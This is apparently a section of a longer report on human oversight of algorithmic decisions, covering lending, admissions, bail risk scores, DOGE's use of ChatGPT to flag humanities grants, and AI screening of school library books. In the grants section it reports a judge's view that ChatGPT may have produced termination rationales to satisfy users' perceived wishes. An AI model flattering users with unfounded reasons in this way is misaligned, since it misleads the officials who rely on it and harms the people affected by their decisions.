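The other difficulty is that the generic AI was unfair but not inaccurate. Its recommended applicants did better than the fair AI's, so a lender who discounted the grades for gender and nationality could expect to lose money by it. An employer who pays recruiters by results gives them the same incentive. The experiment is therefore good evidence about whether reviewers will give up something to avoid discrimination, and weaker evidence about whether they would notice that a score was factually wrong. (The gain from obeying the AI may also be smaller than the table suggests, because the team did not test its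 models on a separate set of applicants.)

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the unit that ran the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This seems right for reviewers like those in the study, who had a full explanation of the AI and were completely free to reject it but were not told to correct for its bias.

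### Two scores for the same college applicant

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a field experiment in the admissions office of a highly selective American university. Since there is no correct list of whom to admit, they measured "algorithmic sensitivity", the average change in the chance of a favourable decision when reviewers see a higher score instead of a lower one for the same applicant. If reviewers admit 40 percent of applicants when they see the higher score and 30 percent when they see the lower, the sensitivity is 10 percentage points.

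Giving some applicants falsely low scores to see whether admissions officers corrected them would be unethical, so Lee and colleagues built two models that were about equally accurate. Both predicted an applicant's chance of admission from the same kinds of information, but one had learned from one year of past decisions and the other from two. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, the researchers randomly chose which model's prediction to show the officers, as a score from 1 to 10. The officers did not know which model the score came from.

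The two models gave different scores to 73.2 percent of applicants. The average gap across all applicants was about one and a half points on the ten-point scale. Most applicants' scores therefore depended partly on how many years of old files went into the software.

Showing officers the higher score barely changed their decisions. It raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Larger gaps between the two scores did not consistently produce larger effects. There was also no clear effect among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who were much more likely to be admitted.

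An effect of up to about one percentage point remains possible. Only about 4 percent of the applicants with two different scores got in, so one extra percentage point would improve such an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

Lee and colleagues give two explanations for the result, but their design cannot distinguish between them. The officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have taken it seriously but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the arrangement, because officers who take the score seriously might still follow one that is badly wrong.

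The setting also made it easy for the officers to judge independently of the score. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved early attention, never as a recommendation, and did not use it to advance or reject anyone automatically. The officers were experienced and had essays and recommendation letters to read. The researchers did not vary any of these conditions, so they cannot tell which ones mattered.

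The officers also had no known flaw to correct. Neither model was clearly worse, and both were trained on the university's past decisions. If those decisions were unfair to some group, both models could have inherited the unfairness, and swapping one model's score for the other's would not reveal it. Lee and colleagues say their result does not establish that the officers provided the kind of oversight that policies assume.

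### Judges who depart from a risk score

In many American courts, judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial see an advisory score that predicts whether the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) presents what was then the first randomised trial of such scores in real courts. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which computes its scores from nine factors.

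In a trial covering 1,891 cases, judges who saw an algorithm's risk assessment followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and AI. Judges made about as many mistakes with the assessment as without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the judges' decisions to impose cash bail and also found no improvement. They estimated that decisions would have been less accurate if either the risk score or a large language model had replaced the judge.

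In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that when judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode the algorithm, they increased pretrial misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random.

Such a comparison is hard because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues used the change in misconduct from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate how often defendants in a given range of scores would have misbehaved if the court had released all of them. They then compared each judge with an imaginary court that released the same share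 of defendants but chose them by score. A judge therefore does worse than the imaginary court only if she picks the wrong people to release, not because she releases more people than the algorithm recommends.

The remaining tenth of the judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They were no more experienced than the others and had similar politics, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. An agency that monitors reviewers by counting their overrides therefore could not tell the two groups apart.

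The difference seems to come from how the judges used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also relied too heavily on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had committed a serious violent offence on release, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

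These judges' results complicate the argument that a reviewer is useful because she knows things the algorithm doesn't. All of the judges knew more than the algorithm, and most made worse decisions because of it. But the sample has only 62 judges, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, so the account of what good judges do differently is based on about six people.

Judges beat the algorithm in one of the two bail studies and lost to it in the other. The studies covered different courts and tools, which may fully explain the different results, but they also made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm's recommendations as issued, which called for cash bail too often. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's own release rate. An algorithm can rank defendants well by risk but have too strict a cut-off. A judge might then improve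 on it by being more lenient with everyone, even if she is worse at ranking defendants.

Elsewhere, judges have frequently overridden advice to release people and detained them instead, according to evidence Green cites from several American jurisdictions. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of how judges resist such tools, reports that Kentucky introduced a score to reduce detention, but judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities grew, and the overall number of releases did not increase.

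Virginia's judges used their discretion with more mixed results. They sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, but were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk. According to *Ghosting the Machine*, young people would have received longer sentences if the judges had followed the tool. This leniency was a mistake if the only aim of sentencing is to prevent crime, because young people do reoffend more, but many people think that youth is a reason for mercy.

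A recommendation can also change the risk a judge takes by following it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges having less to fear if someone they release on official advice goes on to commit a crime. This is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the judge can blame the algorithm.

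The Kentucky effect is far larger than any effect Lee and colleagues found in admissions. One likely reason is that the Kentucky judges received advice on what to do, while the admissions officers saw only a number. In another version of the paper, Albright also reports that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed the advice more than others.

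### People and AI across many tasks

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. The pooled results use Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare tasks with different scoring.

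People working with an AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). This second gap was a little larger in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), as most reviewers do.

The average combines opposite effects, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both of them (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier set of experiments that used the same screen and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73 percent accurate and people were 55 percent accurate. Together they reached 69 percent, so in every 100 reviews people introduced four more errors than they corrected. The AI was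 also 73 percent accurate on photographs of birds, but people were 81 percent accurate, and together they reached 90 percent.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI has it wrong. This is plausible, and it is a problem for the usual arrangement, in which an organisation buys an algorithm because it is more accurate than the staff and then asks the staff to check it. A more accurate algorithm also leaves less room for reviewers' mistakes. If the algorithm's error rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent and the reviewer still corrects 40 percent of its errors, she can wrongly change only about 0.4 percent of its correct results before she does more harm than good.

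These experiments are old, and most of the systems in them were not generative AI such as chatbots. The result may already have been weakening. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review that adds new studies as they appear, found the same pattern in a more recent set of studies that hardly overlaps with the original one. Generative AI improved people's performance, but people and AI together still did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

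*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports more encouraging results from people who solved problems with a language model. Working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, raised their performance by 24 percentage points on average, and people with the model also beat the model alone. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, still added 16 points. People gained most if they drew information out of the model, checked it for errors and relied on it to the right degree. However, they worked in conversation with the model, which gave them more to do than a reviewer who receives a finished answer. Current models are also much stronger than GPT-4o, so people may have less to add.

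In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found a possible fault in the experiments. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never learned whether they had been right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions that told people the correct answer after each case, so people in most of these studies had no way to discover when the AI was unreliable.

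Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (0.30), although the range of uncertainty included zero. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Dell'Acqua's experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* also suggests that people can learn. Recruiters given a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, an effect that came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

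Learning of this kind depends on finding out which decisions were right. A bail judge could in principle see which released defendants failed to return to court, but a librarian who overrules a program that screens novels will never find out whether she was right. If her managers tell her which decisions they agreed with, she will mainly learn their opinions.

### In the laboratory and at work

In laboratory studies, people generally handle algorithmic advice badly. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which participants predicting reoffending changed their minds in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm.

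Laboratory experiments are useful because researchers know the right answers and can control what people see. But the participants are often members of the public judging a stranger from a short description. They have no colleagues to ask, no training in the work and no reason to worry about what happens to the person afterwards. An experiment can show that people tend to misjudge a score under those conditions, but not how often a trained official would.

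In working institutions, researchers more often find that professionals depart from algorithmic advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, and they see no sign in the court evidence that judges rely on them too much. Virginia's judges used the scores less over time. These findings should reassure people who expect every official to follow the algorithm, but they don't show that officials review its advice well. The judges Angelova and colleagues studied also departed from the algorithm, and most did worse as a result.

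Field studies that record only how often officials agree with a score also miss changes in where discretion is used. Lee and colleagues cite research by sociologists who observed a police department and a criminal court and found that algorithms tended to push discretion into less visible parts of the organisation.

Judges and admissions officers are also unusually free to disagree with the algorithm. A judge decides in her own name, and the university told its officers that the score was only a guide. A junior clerk who has to confirm several hundred flagged names by the end of the week has less authority and less time, and may well behave more like the laboratory participants. Lee and colleagues warn that their result may not hold where reviewers lack expertise or where managers reward compliance.

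The best evidence that reviewers can catch a faulty algorithm in practice comes from child welfare. Hotline staff see a risk score for each report of possible abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined their decisions when the displayed score was wrong. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the report itself, so they could notice a score that made no sense.

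Lee and colleagues also cite a study of call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation, and the workers reduced it to 9 percent. That is a large correction if the gap was unjustified. But the gap measures equal treatment, and it does not show whether the workers picked out the children who were in danger.

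## Humanities grants cancelled with the help of ChatGPT

In April 2025, US government officials cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants without reading the applications. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museum collections, documentary films and similar projects. They were worth over $100 million in total, or roughly $70,000 each on average.

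The officials worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that President Trump set up in January 2025. They used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to sort the grants. On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon, of the federal district court in Manhattan, ruled the terminations unlawful. The officials had to testify under oath, so her 143-page opinion gives an unusually detailed account of how government officials used a chatbot.

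### Why agreeing nine times in ten is not rubber-stamping

An application to the endowment normally goes through four stages. A panel of outside experts reads and rates it, and the endowment's staff review the panel's work. The National Council on the Humanities, a body of 26 private citizens, then recommends whether to fund it. The chair makes the final decision, and chairs have accepted more than 90 percent of the council's recommendations.

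The chair sees only the applications left after several rounds of selection, so frequent agreement with the council is less suspicious than a clerk's equally frequent agreement with a computer would be. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the council recommends 160, and the chair funds 150. The chair has agreed with 94 percent of the council's recommendations, yet the endowment has turned down 85 percent of the applicants. If one in twenty of the council's recommendations is a mistake, a chair who studied every file and never erred would still agree with the council 95 percent of the time.

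As with clerks who follow a credit score, how often a chair agrees with the council does not by itself show whether the chair is careful. But even a chair who approved the council's list without checking it would be acting on the opinion of specialists who had read each application. Frequent agreement is harmless if the recommendations rest on a real examination of each case, and the chair can still refuse an occasional recommendation.

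### From staff ratings to a chatbot

In January 2025 Trump signed executive orders against federal support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and for what the orders called gender ideology. The endowment's staff, who knew the programmes, rated how closely each existing grant was connected with these subjects.

Two DOGE officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then made their own selection, using lists of keywords to find suspect grants. A keyword can show that a text mentions a subject, but not what the author thinks about it. A historian who attacks diversity programmes and one who defends them will use many of the same words.

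The officials also had a spreadsheet with a short description of each grant. They gave these descriptions to ChatGPT and asked whether each one related at all to DEI, without defining the term. The chatbot had to answer yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters, about twenty words.

Each step left less information to check. An application sets out what the applicant wants to study, why it matters, how the work will proceed and what it will cost. The description reduced this to a few lines, and the chatbot reduced those lines to one word and a short reason. Checking whether the reason was sound meant going back to the application. CBS News reports that, according to the opinion, DOGE staff acknowledged that they had not examined any applications or underlying materials when they chose which grants to flag.

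Reading all 1,400 applications would have been slow but possible. At an hour each, it would have taken two people about four months, or ten people about four weeks. The endowment also employed people who already knew many of the projects.

Accounts of the ruling differ on how officials used ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that they admitted using it to search for grants connected in any way with DEI, and that they used it to identify grants for termination. CBS News reports that it helped them come up with rationales for ending grants. Both accounts can be true, since the same answer contained a yes or no and a reason, but they imply different failures. If the chatbot determined which grants to end, people lost funding because of its mistakes. If the officials had already decided to end a grant, the chatbot only supplied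 a justification, and greater accuracy would not have helped the grantee.

### What the question caught

One of the projects ChatGPT classified as DEI was a history of plastics in cities. On an ordinary understanding of the term, this is a false positive. The project could be linked to DEI because plastic waste and plastic factories are often near poorer neighbourhoods, but nearly all urban history has a similar link and would also count as DEI by that standard.

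A museum in High Point, North Carolina, had a grant to replace its heating and air-conditioning system. ChatGPT linked the project to DEI on the grounds that better conditions for the collection would give diverse audiences more access to it. The same reasoning would apply to many other grants, including one to repair the roof of any public building, so it gives no reason to single out this one.

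The chatbot also answered yes for a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis forced into slave labour. This answer is harder to call a mistake, because the film is about women and a persecuted minority, and an official who counts any such subject as related to DEI would also say yes. The problem lies in the question, which makes a film about the Holocaust suspect because of whom it is about.

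### The tool and the instruction

One way to separate ChatGPT's errors from those caused by the question's wording is to imagine a careful person answering the same question. She would probably say no to the air conditioning, and perhaps to the plastics, so those errors are at least partly ChatGPT's. She might well say yes to the documentary, because the words "at all" leave her little choice, so that error belongs to the people who wrote the question.

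In a passage of the opinion that the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, quotes, McMahon wrote that ChatGPT may have inferred from repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to end grants. It could then have supplied those reasons "simply in order to satisfy the user's perceived demand". She thought the lack of reasoning in many of the rationales supported this suspicion.

This is a plausible guess, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. How far it explains these answers depends on how the officials entered the descriptions. A chatbot that receives hundreds of similar requests in one conversation can pick up a pattern from them. If each request starts a new conversation, with no stored memory of earlier ones, the chatbot has only the current question to work from. But that question was already slanted, because the officials asked for any connection, however remote,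 and did not ask for evidence against one.

The instruction's other faults are easier to establish. It didn't define DEI, so the chatbot could apply one meaning to a museum and another to a film. It also didn't let the chatbot answer that a description was too short to tell. It limited answers to 120 characters, which left no room to weigh anything, so strong and weak connections to DEI produced answers of the same length and apparent confidence.

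A better instruction would have defined the term, included the full application, asked the chatbot to quote the passage its answer was based on, and allowed "unclear" as an answer. An official could then have checked the quotation in a minute or two, and the museum would probably have kept its grant for air conditioning.

A more accurate tool would not have made the terminations lawful. If it had flagged exactly the grants for work expressing views the administration disliked, the government would have singled out those views more efficiently. Accuracy helps only if the criterion is a permissible reason for the decision, and a reviewer who checks outputs one at a time may never ask whether it is.

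### People at every stage

People took part throughout, and on an organisation chart this would look like three layers of human oversight. The endowment's staff rated the grants, DOGE officials chose the keywords and wrote the question, and the notices carried the signature of the acting chair, Michael McDonald.

McDonald did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT, so he could not guard against automation bias. People read a reason differently depending on where they think it came from. An official who receives a list with a short rationale beside each grant will naturally assume that a colleague looked at the grant and wrote down a conclusion. Had McDonald known that a chatbot wrote the rationales from a few lines of text, he could have asked to see the prompt or tried it on some grants that everyone agreed were harmless.

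When lawyers questioned McDonald under oath about some of the rationales, he disowned them, so he could recognise bad reasons when asked about them. That is easier a year later, with a lawyer pointing them out, and his testimony does not prove that he would have objected in April 2025. Still, it suggests that lack of competence was not the main problem.

Telling the acting chair about ChatGPT might have changed little, because the court found that the DOGE officials were making the decisions. Even if he had spotted every error, he would still have needed the power to take a grant off the list. Fox and Cavanaugh knew they were using a chatbot, and they did not read the applications either. Disclosure is necessary for this kind of review, but it does not help if the reviewer does not want to check.

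No one person brought together the conditions for meaningful review. The staff knew the grants, the DOGE officials controlled the outcome, and the applications were on file. In the ordinary process the chair also relies on other people's reading, but the panels and the council pass on a judgement about the work itself, whereas in April 2025 McDonald received a judgement about a summary.

The default outcome also changed. In the ordinary process, an application that nobody supports gets no money, and the applicant is no worse off. The grantees in 2025 already had their awards and had planned around them. Once the notices went out, anyone who did nothing lost the grant, and it took thirteen months to get a court to examine the reasons.

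### What the court decided

The plaintiffs were three scholarly associations, together with the Authors Guild, whose members included grant holders. McMahon ruled for them on three grounds.

The terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may not withdraw money to punish a point of view, even though it does not have to fund anyone's research. The terminations also violated the guarantee of equal protection that courts find in the Fifth Amendment, which limits the government's power to treat people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. DOGE had no statutory authority to end the grants, because Congress gave the power over them to the endowment and its chair. Bloomberg Government reports that McMahon also found the terminations contrary to Congress's purpose in creating the agency.

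None of these holdings makes it illegal for an official to use a chatbot. The ruling on authority would have been the same if DOGE had sorted the grants by hand. McMahon also did not have to decide how much human involvement is enough, as a European court might have to under data protection law. The case is therefore a weak precedent against careless use of AI in general. If an agency head with proper authority used the same spreadsheet and chatbot to look for a lawful reason to cancel grants, such as duplicate funding, a challenge based on this case would not obviously succeed.

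The ruling is more useful on responsibility. The government argued that ChatGPT had made the classifications, which would mean that no official had singled out a viewpoint or a group. McMahon rejected this argument because officials picked the tool, wrote the question and acted on the answers, and ChatGPT had no power to cancel a grant. If the argument had succeeded, an agency could have avoided constitutional limits by having software apply a forbidden test. SCHUFA made a similar argument about its credit scores.

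The government had better arguments than this one. A new administration may change what it spends money on, and the endowment had said it wanted to redirect funds towards the President's priorities. Choosing among humanities projects also means judging their content, because a panel cannot choose between book proposals without considering what the books are about. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court let the government consider "decency" when it awarded arts grants, and gave it more freedom as a funder than it has as a regulator.

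But *Finley* concerned a vague criterion that was only one of many considered in awarding new grants, and the Supreme Court warned that using subsidies to suppress disfavoured ideas would be a different matter. DOGE was taking back awards that experts had already approved, and it based its decisions mostly on a single yes-or-no answer about each grant's subject. An administration that announced new priorities and applied them to the next round of applications would have had a much stronger legal position.

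The government also argued that cancelling a grant is a breach of contract, so the claims belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to reverse a policy. This is probably its best argument for an appeal, because in 2025 the Supreme Court twice sided with the administration on similar points in emergency rulings about education and health research grants. McMahon's decision is less vulnerable to this argument than the decisions in those cases, because it rests on the Constitution and DOGE's lack of authority rather than on the terms of the grants.

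### Whether the grants came back

The plaintiffs described the result as a restoration. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) titled its statement *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding*, which names the wrong endowment. A lawyer quoted by the Authors Guild described the ruling as "reinstating" more than $100 million in grants.

The order itself is narrower. It declares the terminations "without legal effect", as quoted by ACLS, and permanently bars the government from enforcing them. This restores the grants to their legal status in March 2025. Grantees are not paid automatically, because the endowment still has to process payments and decide what to do about projects whose dates have passed. These statements came out right after the ruling, while the government could still appeal, so they are evidence of what the plaintiffs had won in court, not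 of how many grantees had been paid.

Courts also cannot undo some of the losses. A scholar who gave up a research year when her grant ended can receive the money later, but she has already spent the year on something else.

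## School library books screened by AI

No librarian has read all of the thousands of books in a school library, so when a new rule forbids certain content, someone has to decide whether to keep books that nobody on the staff remembers well. Administrators in Iowa, Texas and Greater Manchester have used AI for part of this work, with very different amounts of human checking.

### Nineteen books in Mason City

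In May 2023 Iowa passed a law requiring every book in a school library to be "age-appropriate" and free of any description or depiction of a sex act. Mason City's school district has about 3,500 students, nine school libraries and hundreds of classroom collections. Bridgette Exman, an assistant superintendent, said in a statement that it was "simply not feasible to read every book" (Schmidt, 2023, *19 books pulled from Mason City school libraries*).

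Staff at an Iowa school district collected lists of commonly challenged books, kept those challenged over sexual content, and removed any the district did not own. This left about 50 titles, according to *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023). The district then asked ChatGPT whether each book contained a description of a sex act. It supplied only the title, so the answer depended on what ChatGPT had learned about the book in training.

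ChatGPT answered yes for 19 books. Exman later wrote in *The New York Times* that every yes came with a "but" about the scene's literary value or context. Iowa's law made no exception for literary value, so these qualifications could not exempt a book from the law. The superintendent compared the 19 titles with BookLooks, a website where parents review books, and a school librarian looked over the final list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Iowa school district used ChatGPT* (2023).

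The district had announced the removals by 11 August, but a week later staff were still reading the flagged books. They put three back because, as Exman wrote, "A.I. was wrong." One was *Friday Night Lights*, about a Texas high school football team. ChatGPT had answered yes when the district asked about the book, but no when an Inquirer reporter did. The book's author, Buzz Bissinger, protested publicly and exchanged emails with Exman before she reread it.

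At least 3 of the 19 flags, or 16 percent, were therefore false positives. Exman describes no similar check of the 30 or so titles that ChatGPT cleared, so the number it missed is unknown. The other 16 flagged books stayed out of the school libraries. On 5 September, Hlas (2023) reported in *“Friday Night Lights” no longer banned in Mason City schools* that *The Handmaid's Tale*, *The Color Purple* and *Beloved* were still banned.

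Exman argues that she used AI to keep books on the shelves. ChatGPT did limit the damage compared with the approach of some other Iowa districts, which told teachers to remove every book they had not read or could not fully remember. The Intercept (2023) argued that Republican lawmakers, not AI, were banning the books. This is probably right about the 16 books, because a careful reader applying the same law would also have had to remove *Beloved*. It does not explain the removal of the three books that the law never covered.

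### The New Braunfels review

Texas's Senate Bill 13 (SB 13), in force since 1 September 2025, is vaguer. *S.B. No. 13* (Texas Legislature, 2025) requires state library standards to prohibit "indecent" content, which portrays sexual or excretory organs or activities in a "patently offensive" way, and "profane" content, meaning grossly offensive language that amounts to a public nuisance.

The school board in New Braunfels, a city near San Antonio, closed its middle and high school libraries on 13 October 2025 so that staff could review more than 50,000 titles. After parents and students objected, it reopened them on 27 October, as Community Impact (2025) reported.

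The Texas Freedom to Read Project, a campaign group, obtained the district's log through a records request. According to K-12 Dive, an education news site, the records list over 3,000 books that the district had reviewed or would review with AI, and about 1,500 that it had removed, restricted or moved to older readers since June 2025. PEN America, a writers' organisation that campaigns against book bans, counts all of the latter as bans. Its definition includes moving *Romeo and Juliet* from a middle school to a high school, so the number of books that no student in the district can borrow is smaller.

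It is unclear how many of these decisions began with AI. The district told K-12 Dive that internal tools and outside vendors made the first flags. But the log contains notes such as "adult classics move up", which look like a rule that people made about books written for adults. Such a rule would explain why *War and Peace* and *The Three Musketeers* are in the records.

Parents could not easily follow the review. The district's website listed about 450 books that staff had removed or were reviewing. KSAT's *Records show New Braunfels ISD pulling, restricting more books* (2026) describes over 600 titles, apparently different ones, that staff had marked "Weeded: SB13" in the records. The district said any removal not listed on its website was normal library maintenance, which is hard to reconcile with a label that includes the law's number.

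Nobody has reported a general return of the books. PEN America says the district later removed the young adult novel *Allegedly*, although parents and teachers on the review committee seem to have thought it mattered to students.

### The list of reasons in Salford

No law required the Lowry Academy, a secondary school in Salford, Greater Manchester, to screen its library. Most of what is known comes from its former librarian and from documents seen by Index on Censorship, a group that campaigns for free expression. The group's *School book banning escalates in the UK* (2026) calls the librarian Emily.

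According to Emily, the headteacher objected in November 2025 to *Men Who Hate Women*, Laura Bates's book about misogynist networks, and Emily moved it to the staff library. More books then disappeared from the shelves. The school closed the library and asked Emily to remove books that were for adults, had upsetting themes or could be "inappropriate", a word it did not define. She spent a day taking out 15 to 20 books, and says she ended up removing biographies of Second World War airmen.

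The school later gave her a list of 193 entries with reasons for removal. Many entries were single volumes of manga series. In one document, the school acknowledged that AI had categorised the books but called the result "broadly accurate".

An accurate description of a book can still be a bad reason to keep it from students. "Race, discrimination" describes Reni Eddo-Lodge's *Why I'm No Longer Talking to White People About Race*, but it doesn't explain why a fifteen-year-old should not read it. The entry for Terry Pratchett's *Soul Music* listed sexual material, violence, abuse and other things that the novel "may include". A reviewer cannot check such a vague warning against the text. The School Libraries Group, a professional body that supported Emily, said that none of it was true of the book.

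Elliott notes in *Librarian 'gobsmacked' after school uses AI to remove 200 books from shelves* that nobody outside the school knows whether AI also chose the books to remove. If it did not, AI supplied reasons for decisions that people had already made, as may have happened with the humanities grants.

The school based its disciplinary investigation of Emily on the list, and she resigned. In January 2026 the council's safeguarding process found that she had caused no direct harm but had failed to follow safeguarding procedures, according to Index on Censorship's *Greater Manchester school library censorship* (2026).

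The school told The Mill, which identified it in *Revealed*, that it did not recognise Emily's version of events. It said it had sorted the books by age and returned them, apart from a "very small number" whose content was unsuitable even for older pupils. Both accounts could be largely true. Index quotes a school email about books that the safeguarding lead "has removed from the library", so the removals happened, but the email does not show how many books are still missing. The school also conceded in a report that staff seemed to have removed several books "based on assumptions about potential themes".

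### How a list shifts the burden of argument

| | Mason City | New Braunfels | Salford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Yes-or-no answers on about 50 titles | Flags for staff to review | Written reasons; role in choosing titles unknown |
| Human check at the time of removal | A website comparison and a librarian's look at the list | Staff review of unknown depth | A safeguarding lead's judgement, then an audit by a librarian under investigation |
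| Later check | Staff read several of the books | Review continued, with a committee for at least one book | The school says it sorted the books by age |
| Result for the books | 3 of 19 returned | About 1,500 removed, restricted or moved to older readers | Most returned, according to the school |

Iowa's ban on books depicting sex acts was fairly precise, though the state gave schools no guidance on applying it. The terms "patently offensive" and "inappropriate" can cover almost anything someone objects to. Standards like these put far more books in doubt than anyone can read. Mason City and New Braunfels were also in a hurry, because Mason City wanted to finish before term started and New Braunfels had shut students out of its libraries. No one has reported a deadline at the Lowry Academy, but it was building a disciplinary case. A list helped in each place because it narrowed a whole library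 to a set of named books.

If staff take a flagged book off the shelf while it waits for review, it stays off until somebody reads it, answers the complaint and takes responsibility for returning it. That person runs a risk. In Iowa, for example, the law held individual teachers and librarians accountable for keeping a forbidden book, and they had no comparable reason to fear removing a permitted one. In Salford, the person best placed to defend the books was accused of stocking them. A flagged book's return therefore depends on someone being willing to defend it, whereas voters flagged by a database can send in their own proof of citizenship.

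In some ways, SB 13 protects a book better after a formal complaint than after a flag from screening software. When a parent, employee or resident files a written challenge, the district must withdraw the book until it decides. But the school board must act at its first open meeting after about 90 days, people can appeal, and if the board keeps the book, it can ignore new challenges to it for two years. A flag from the district's software is not a written challenge, so the law does not require staff to withdraw the book. If they do withdraw it, SB 13 sets no deadline for a decision and provides no appeal, and the software can flag the same book again a month later.

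Defaults can affect many readers. Cy-Fair, a Texas district with over 114,000 students, keeps more than 10,000 books from them by default. Only about 10 percent of students had permission to go beyond the restrictions last school year, according to the Texas Freedom to Read Project's *News & Updates*. Some parents surely approve of the restrictions, but others may not know about them.

### What screening software looks at

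New Braunfels bought software from Bookmarked, a Texas company, under a contract worth nearly $9,000. 404 Media's *‘BLOCKADE’* quotes a November 2025 email in which a librarian in the district complained that the software seemed to flag more books each time staff ran it. She also suspected, though she said she could not be sure, that it flagged a book for any sensitive content, whereas staff were supposed to judge the book as a whole.

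Bookmarked's chief executive, Steve Wandler, told K-12 Dive that the software compared books' titles with online complaints and with lists of books that other districts had banned or campaign groups had circulated. It did not examine the books' contents, he said. The software could therefore flag a book because another district had removed it, which may explain the growing number of flags. However, the company's emails to New Braunfels promised AI analysis of content, so the librarian had good reason to be confused about what a flag meant.

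Wandler said that at least 150 Texas districts work with the company. If they remove books because of its flags, those removals can become grounds for flagging the same books elsewhere. Twenty districts that followed one list would then appear to have judged the books independently. The news site Common Dreams quotes a warning about this "snowball effect" in its coverage of an October 2026 report by PEN America. Wandler told K-12 Dive that he shared the concern, and the company planned to release a version in August that would assess content.

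Class-Shelf Plus, a competing product, gives books traffic-light risk ratings. Its vendor said in a press release, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Is Supercharging the War on Libraries, Education, and Human Knowledge*, that districts "may reduce manual review workloads by more than 80%". The company's president said the software was still in a pilot and would pick out a small subset of titles that might need review.

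The 80 percent figure measures work saved, not accuracy. In a collection of 10,000 books, it would leave staff with 2,000 to review. If the other 8,000 stay on the shelf, students lose no books to the screening. But a district could save just as much time by removing every red-rated book without reading it, and students would then lose a book for every false positive.

Campaigners who want books removed have their own scanners. One of them, BLOCKADE, scores a book using a list of about 300 words and instructs the AI not to explain its decisions. Brooke Stephens, who runs a site that rates books for such campaigns, wrote that AI generally flags too much rather than too little. Jessica Horton, who monitors book challenges in a Utah district, told 404 Media that review committees relying on the site's reports were more inclined to remove books. She said she won some appeals in which those reports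 had taken a book out of context.

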